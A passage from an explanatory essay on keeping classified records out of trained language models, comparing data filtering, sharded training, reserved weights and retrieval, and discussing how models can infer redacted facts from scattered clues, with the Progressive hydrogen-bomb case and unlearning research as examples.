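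An agency could do better than dividing its records at random. Bourtoule and colleagues showed that grouping the data most likely to need deletion saves work. The agency could put the five Larch documents in one part, perhaps with everything else from the same compartment, and discard that part before release.

Combining the models' answers is harder. SISA was designed for classification, where each model votes for a label, so *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) needed new ways to combine answers for tasks such as estimating totals and generating data. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) continues the work on classification, using a type of network common in image recognition.

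A language model could average the probabilities that its parts give each next token, but this works badly for rare facts. Suppose one of 20 parts was trained on the Larch memo and gives "40" a probability of 90%, while the other 19 each give it 1%. The average is about 5.5%, so even a cleared user would probably get the wrong answer. The agency could send Larch questions only to the part trained on the memo, but then it would need software to decide which part should get each question.

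This approach also needs a lot of storage. Twenty models the size of Llama 3.1 70B would take about 2.6 terabytes, and saving a copy of each model before each of 50 slices would take about 130 terabytes. A large laboratory could afford the storage, but running 20 models for every question would be a continuing expense.

### Leaving secrets in the library

A model doesn't need to memorize the Larch number to answer a question about it. With retrieval, the arrangement German described, software can check whether the user is allowed to see the memo before adding the relevant page to the prompt.

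Filtered models can still use text in a prompt. This is a weakness when the weights are released, but *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the operator of a hosted model could take advantage of it by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge. The operator could then change someone's access without changing the model's weights.

Ordinary redaction works again with this arrangement. The model answers users without clearance from the redacted memo and cleared users from the original. If the government declassifies the number, an archivist replaces the file. If a reviewer finds that a secret got through, removing the document stops the model from using it in new sessions, although the operator can't take back answers already given.

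Ordinary redaction failures can also occur in the library. Software that extracts text from a PDF may read the words beneath a black box, so a badly redacted memo could be even easier to exploit there than on a screen. The library also has to enforce the access rules for each user and document. If the operator later trains a model on saved conversations, the secrets in them end up in the weights.

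Retrieval may also be less useful than training. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* were easy to answer from a single abstract, but an engineer might want a model that has absorbed the habits and unwritten assumptions in 40 years of reports, which no search could fit into a prompt. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on a subject may be less effective than including it from the start of training. For looking up depot numbers, however, retrieval has an advantage besides secrecy, because the user can check the answer against the page.

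### Choosing between the four

The table compares the options for an agency that wants to use its secret records internally and release a model without them.

| Design | Main cost | Usefulness | If someone mislabels a secret document | Help for a model already trained on secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the data | Cheap filtering, but a separate training run for each version | Good outside the filtered subject | The model learns from it, and correcting the mistake means retraining | None without retraining |
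| Reserve weights | Special training software and somewhat slower learning | One run gives full and reduced versions | Much of its effect may go to the reserved weights, without a guarantee | None without retraining |
| Train separate parts | Many models to store and run | Weaker parts that are hard to combine | It may remain in a part the agency keeps | Only if the developer built the model this way |
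| Use a document library | Searching and longer prompts for every question | Good for facts, weaker for expertise | The wrong person may see it until someone corrects the label | None, but the agency can switch to a clean model |

All four need someone to recognize the secrets first, and classification markings are an unreliable guide. Most of the wrongly declassified documents in the Department of Energy's twelfth report had incorrect or missing markings, so a filter that relied on the markings would have let them into the training data. Recognizing a secret from its content works better, but a guard roster that gives only indirect clues to the Larch number may not look secret.

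Mistakes are easiest to correct in the library, so it is the best place for individual facts that many people need to look up. If staff need a model with deeper knowledge of the archive, the agency could add adapters or separate models for each compartment and keep them on its own servers. It would release only weights trained on records it had already cleared.

None of this helps with an ordinary model that has already learned from a mixed archive. Its owner can try to make it unlearn the secrets, or go back to a copy saved before they entered the training data. An agency that is about to start training can use the least sensitive records first and save a copy before each more sensitive batch, so that much less training has to be repeated if it goes back to an earlier copy.

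## Can a model work out what was removed?

Data filters, removable modules and document libraries all depend on someone recognizing which text gives a secret away. But some secrets are not stated on any page, and a reader has to piece them together from pages that look harmless. Classification officers have dealt with this problem for decades, always assuming that a person would have to piece the secret together.

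### Secrets that no single page states

Most people who classify documents are making derivative decisions. They are writing something new that draws on information an official has already classified, and they have to decide how to mark it. CDSE's *Derivative Classification Training* (2012), a course for US defense staff, teaches three grounds for that decision. Adamo Security's *Understand derivative classification and how to avoid common mistakes* explains them roughly as follows:

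- **Contained in:** the new document states the classified information, word for word or in paraphrase.
- **Revealed by:** the document doesn't state the information, but a reader could infer it.
- **Compilation:** the document combines unclassified pieces that together disclose something classified.

The staff history contains the Larch number in different words. A letter saying that Larch held five more warheads than Cedar would reveal that Larch held 40, since Cedar's count of 35 is public. As an example of compilation, suppose the other three Larch documents are unclassified and each holds one clue. A reader who knows only that the number has two digits starts with 90 possibilities.

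| Document | Clue | Possibilities with this clue alone | Possibilities with only the other two clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery schedule | Warheads arrived in full loads of four, and none left | 22 | 3 |
| Guard roster | The shift size was standard for 30 to 50 warheads | 21 | 4 |
| Budget letter | The depot filled every one of its ten-warhead racks | 9 | 5 |

The only number that fits all three clues is 40.

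The nuclear rules divide this last ground into "association" and, in the narrow sense, "compilation". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* (Restricted Data and two related categories) defines association as a few different facts that make a classified statement when combined in a specific way, as the Larch clues do. Compilation involves a large number of often similar items whose selection, arrangement or completeness makes the collection worth classifying.

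When an official marks individual passages, each associated fact gets the marking of the combined statement, so a reviewer can see what to cut. Matter classified by compilation never has markings on individual passages. The secret belongs to the collection as a whole, so there is no single line to black out. A model trained on a very large unclassified archive might also fit this description, because the rule covers electronic matter and a model draws on the whole collection at once.

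### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb by the journalist Howard Morland. Morland said the information in it was already public. The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that it could classify even public information if that information, "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", threatened immediate and irreparable harm to the country.

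In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren sided with the government, partly because Morland's article contained concepts he could not find in public sources. Warren added that even if some of the information was public, Morland's skill also mattered, because Morland had to recognize the relevant facts and ask the right questions or make the right guesses. Warren compared this to the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

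A column in the New York Law Journal pointed out that, because there had been no leak or theft, the government's case depended on the idea that nuclear information is "born classified". Higher courts never settled the matter. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the government gave up its case after other publications printed the information, and the magazine ran the article that November.

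The ruling is therefore a weak precedent. Warren found that some of the concepts were not public, so the ruling doesn't directly decide whether purely public facts can together amount to a secret. Regardless of the outcome, a careful reader can sometimes work out a secret that none of the sources contains.

### Latent information

Released papers are harmless until someone like Morland reads them, but a released model already has some of Morland's skill and can apply it to whatever knowledge its owner left in the weights.

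Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish what a model saw in training from what it can work out. Observed information is data that training explicitly presented to the model. Latent information was never presented, but someone can derive or draw it out of the model using the patterns it learned. In their example, one training document says that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The latent information is that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. (They also describe higher-order concepts, such as an artistic style or the ability to reason mathematically, which combine a great deal of both kinds.)

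Retraining from scratch without certain documents removes observed information. Cooper and colleagues argue that this can't guarantee what the new model will produce, because the model may derive the same information from the documents that remain. Developers can remove more, but it is hard to know where to stop. High-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, for example, but removing all of it would take out far more than developers intended.

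They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, apparently because the training data included people's holiday photographs from places like Disney World. This is weaker evidence of derivation than it first seems, because the photographs showed Mickey Mouse. It's more like the staff history that repeats the Larch number, where the secret remains in a document nobody thought to remove.

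*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines removal in a way that accounts for inference. Let *K* be the facts in a model before unlearning, *U* the facts that unlearning removed, and *R* a set of rules for combining facts. A fact is deeply unlearned if it can't be deduced by applying *R* to the remaining facts, *K* minus *U*. If the fact is gone but can still be deduced, the unlearning was superficial. The best deep unlearning removes as few other facts as possible.

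If the agency removes the memo, the staff history and the budget letter's clue, the model has deeply unlearned the Larch number, because 40 no longer follows from the other two clues. But those clues still narrow 90 possibilities to five, so a guess has a one in five chance of being right. The definition covers only whether the number can be deduced, so it doesn't account for this partial loss of secrecy. To get back to one in 90, the agency would have to remove all three clues.

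In one case reported in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a model that had undergone unlearning seemed to have lost the fact that the company Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. Its uncertainty about this fact, measured as entropy, had risen from 0.41 to 1.21. But its entropy was still fairly low for the claims that Oxford Properties owns a company called Brookfield Office Properties (0.73) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.36).

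In another example, the model could apparently no longer state that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey, but it could still state that a neighboring town is. Somerset is therefore a good guess for Bridgewater, but neighboring towns can be in different counties, so a search for strict logical proofs would miss this inference.

Removing supporting facts can also damage the model's other knowledge. *GONE* (2026), which tests unlearning with chains of two and three facts, reports that accuracy on neighboring facts falls when they are closely connected to the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as working backward from the target to find which premises to remove. An agency might be able to list the premises for the Larch number, because most of them are in its own files.

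### A city that no document named

In the Philadelphia example, a model could combine the two facts when someone asks about Carlos. It may also partly combine them earlier, during training. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) examines whether a model can infer a fact after developers have redacted every mention of it from the training data.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers gave five large cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements of the distance or direction between a hidden city and a known one, such as that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't just name a near neighbor, and the researchers added random errors to the distances so they wouldn't match figures the model had memorized.

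The researchers trained ten copies of the model, each on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per hidden city. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right answer 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to pick a food commonly eaten in the hidden city, giving the right option a probability of 57% when the wrong options were foods from neighboring countries. No training example mentioned food or included a question asking for a city's name.

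Four other tasks tested different kinds of hidden fact. In one, models saw the results of individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers could correctly identify the coin from the probabilities given by 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that compared them.

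When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 model, it essentially failed to identify the cities. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the answer during training and stored it in their weights. In the same way, a model trained on enough clues about Larch could store the number even if no training document ever stated it. Removing the memo would then not remove the number the model had pieced together from the clues.

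However, the models needed far more evidence than a person with a map would. They had 5,045 clues, while three accurate distances are usually enough to fix a point on a globe. Results were unreliable on harder tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake. They had built their training data around the hidden facts, whereas in a real archive the clues would be scattered through irrelevant text.

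Later studies found that models make similar inferences in other settings, mostly about how they themselves should behave. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites work in which models trained to choose the risky option described themselves as risky, although no training example had called them that. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret examples of behavior they see later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites work in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it were living in the 19th century.

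None of these directly tests whether a newer model could recover a missing fact about the world from scattered records. The 56% also doesn't establish a limit for current models, because GPT-3.5 is old and had to answer without first reasoning in writing. A model that can recall the three Larch clues and work through them step by step needs only simple arithmetic to get to 40.

### An arbitrary number and a law of nature

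A model can work out the Larch number only because other records constrain it. Without those clues, even the most capable model would have to guess among 90 numbers. Physics and logic don't determine the answer, and officials could have sent 41 warheads to Larch. For an arbitrary secret like this one, removal can succeed completely if the agency finds every record that depends on it.

A physical relationship is different because the world itself constrains it. Take a harmless one, and suppose that the government had classified the rule connecting the length of a pendulum to the time it takes to swing. An agency trains a model on no text that mentions the rule. The model still knows that length (*L*) comes in meters and the acceleration due to gravity (*g*) in meters per second squared. Dividing the first by the second gives seconds squared, so the swing time must be

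*T* = constant · √(*L*/*g*)

The time a pendulum takes to swing can't depend on its mass, because nothing else in the problem has units that could cancel the kilograms. For the units to match, the time must also grow with the square root of the length, so a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing. Units alone don't give the constant, which is 2π for small swings, but a little more mechanics or one measurement with a weight on a string does.

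Perfect deletion doesn't protect a secret rule that a model can work out from other information. If a model that never saw the secret text derives the rule in 90% of attempts, an exactly unlearned model will do so too, even though the mathematical guarantee of deletion holds.

The agency could try to remove the premises, but in this case they are units, algebra and mechanics. The rules on nuclear secrecy presume that basic science is unclassified, and a recipient could fill in any missing part from an ordinary textbook.

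Many real secrets probably combine parts that a model could derive with parts that it couldn't. The general form of a relationship may follow from theory, while an important constant came from an expensive experiment. If theory can't predict the constant, a model can't derive it any more than it could derive the Larch number. Before trying to remove anything, an agency could test which secrets can be derived by giving a capable public model the relevant problems on a classified network. Unlearning a result that the public model already reaches by itself would achieve little.

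A recipient who derives a general rule can also test it, as they could test the pendulum rule with a piece of string. But they can't check a guess about a particular fact, such as that Larch held 40 warheads in 1962, without another record.

### A secret with no secret source

If the pendulum rule were about weapons, deriving it could also create a legal problem, because a result can be Restricted Data even if it didn't come from a classified file. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* requires the department to announce in the *Federal Register* when it classifies privately generated information, although the notice need not give any details.

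It's unclear who would be responsible for information a model derived. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Introduction*, the rules apply to any person or agency that generates information that could be Restricted Data. "Person" includes companies, universities and foreign governments, but the definition doesn't mention software. If a customer runs a downloaded model and it derives a weapons secret, the customer and the developer could each say that the other generated it.

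Even if an agency removes every trace of its own documents from a model, the model may still reliably derive a secret relationship. It would then arguably "reveal" that relationship and so count as classified matter. The agency might be unable to release it, even though anyone could buy a commercial model that derives the same result.

When officials decide whether new information is Restricted Data, or whether to declassify existing information, the rules have them consider whether it is so "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" that classifying it would make the system look foolish. If several public models can easily derive a result, that is a good argument for declassifying it. But officials also have to consider how much the information would help an adversary, and a result could be both easy to derive and dangerous.

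### Could a skilled person do the same?

People who favor release can reply that a model working from public knowledge produces nothing that a good physicist with a library couldn't. Experts on the magazine's side made much the same argument in 1979. According to an affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, many competent scientists could have reached Morland's conclusions from public documents and ordinary reasoning.

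That may be true, but it leaves out how long the work takes. Warren accepted that other countries might get the hydrogen bomb eventually, but thought the article could help one get it sooner by letting it "by-pass blind alleys". According to the ruling, French physicists in the late 1930s left an essential step out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction. The step seemed elementary afterward, but no nuclear physicist noticed it was missing for about a year.

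Warren also observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. This is weaker evidence that the ideas were hard to find because, as he acknowledged in the ruling, building the weapon also takes a large industry. That requirement also limits the harm that deriving the ideas can do on its own.

If the recipient can test a relationship that the model derives, a low success rate only raises the cost of finding it. Suppose a model derives a result in 1% of attempts and each attempt costs $100. Three hundred attempts would cost $30,000 and have a 95% chance of including at least one success.

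A model that reasons like a weapons physicist could also greatly help a country that has factories and money but few specialists, though it would add little for a country with its own weapons laboratory. Specialists are scarce and can refuse to help, whereas anyone with the model's weights can run as many copies as their hardware allows.

The reply is stronger if the comparison is with models that anyone can already download. If the public model that an agency started from derives a result as easily as the agency's cleansed version, releasing the cleansed version reveals nothing new about that result. But the cleansed version may be better at deriving it. Fine-tuning on decades of weapons reports could teach a model which approximations work and which approaches fail, and that judgment could remain after the agency removed every secret sentence. If it raised the success rate in the example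 from 1% to 10%, a recipient would need 29 attempts for the same 95% chance, and the cost would fall from $30,000 to $2,900.
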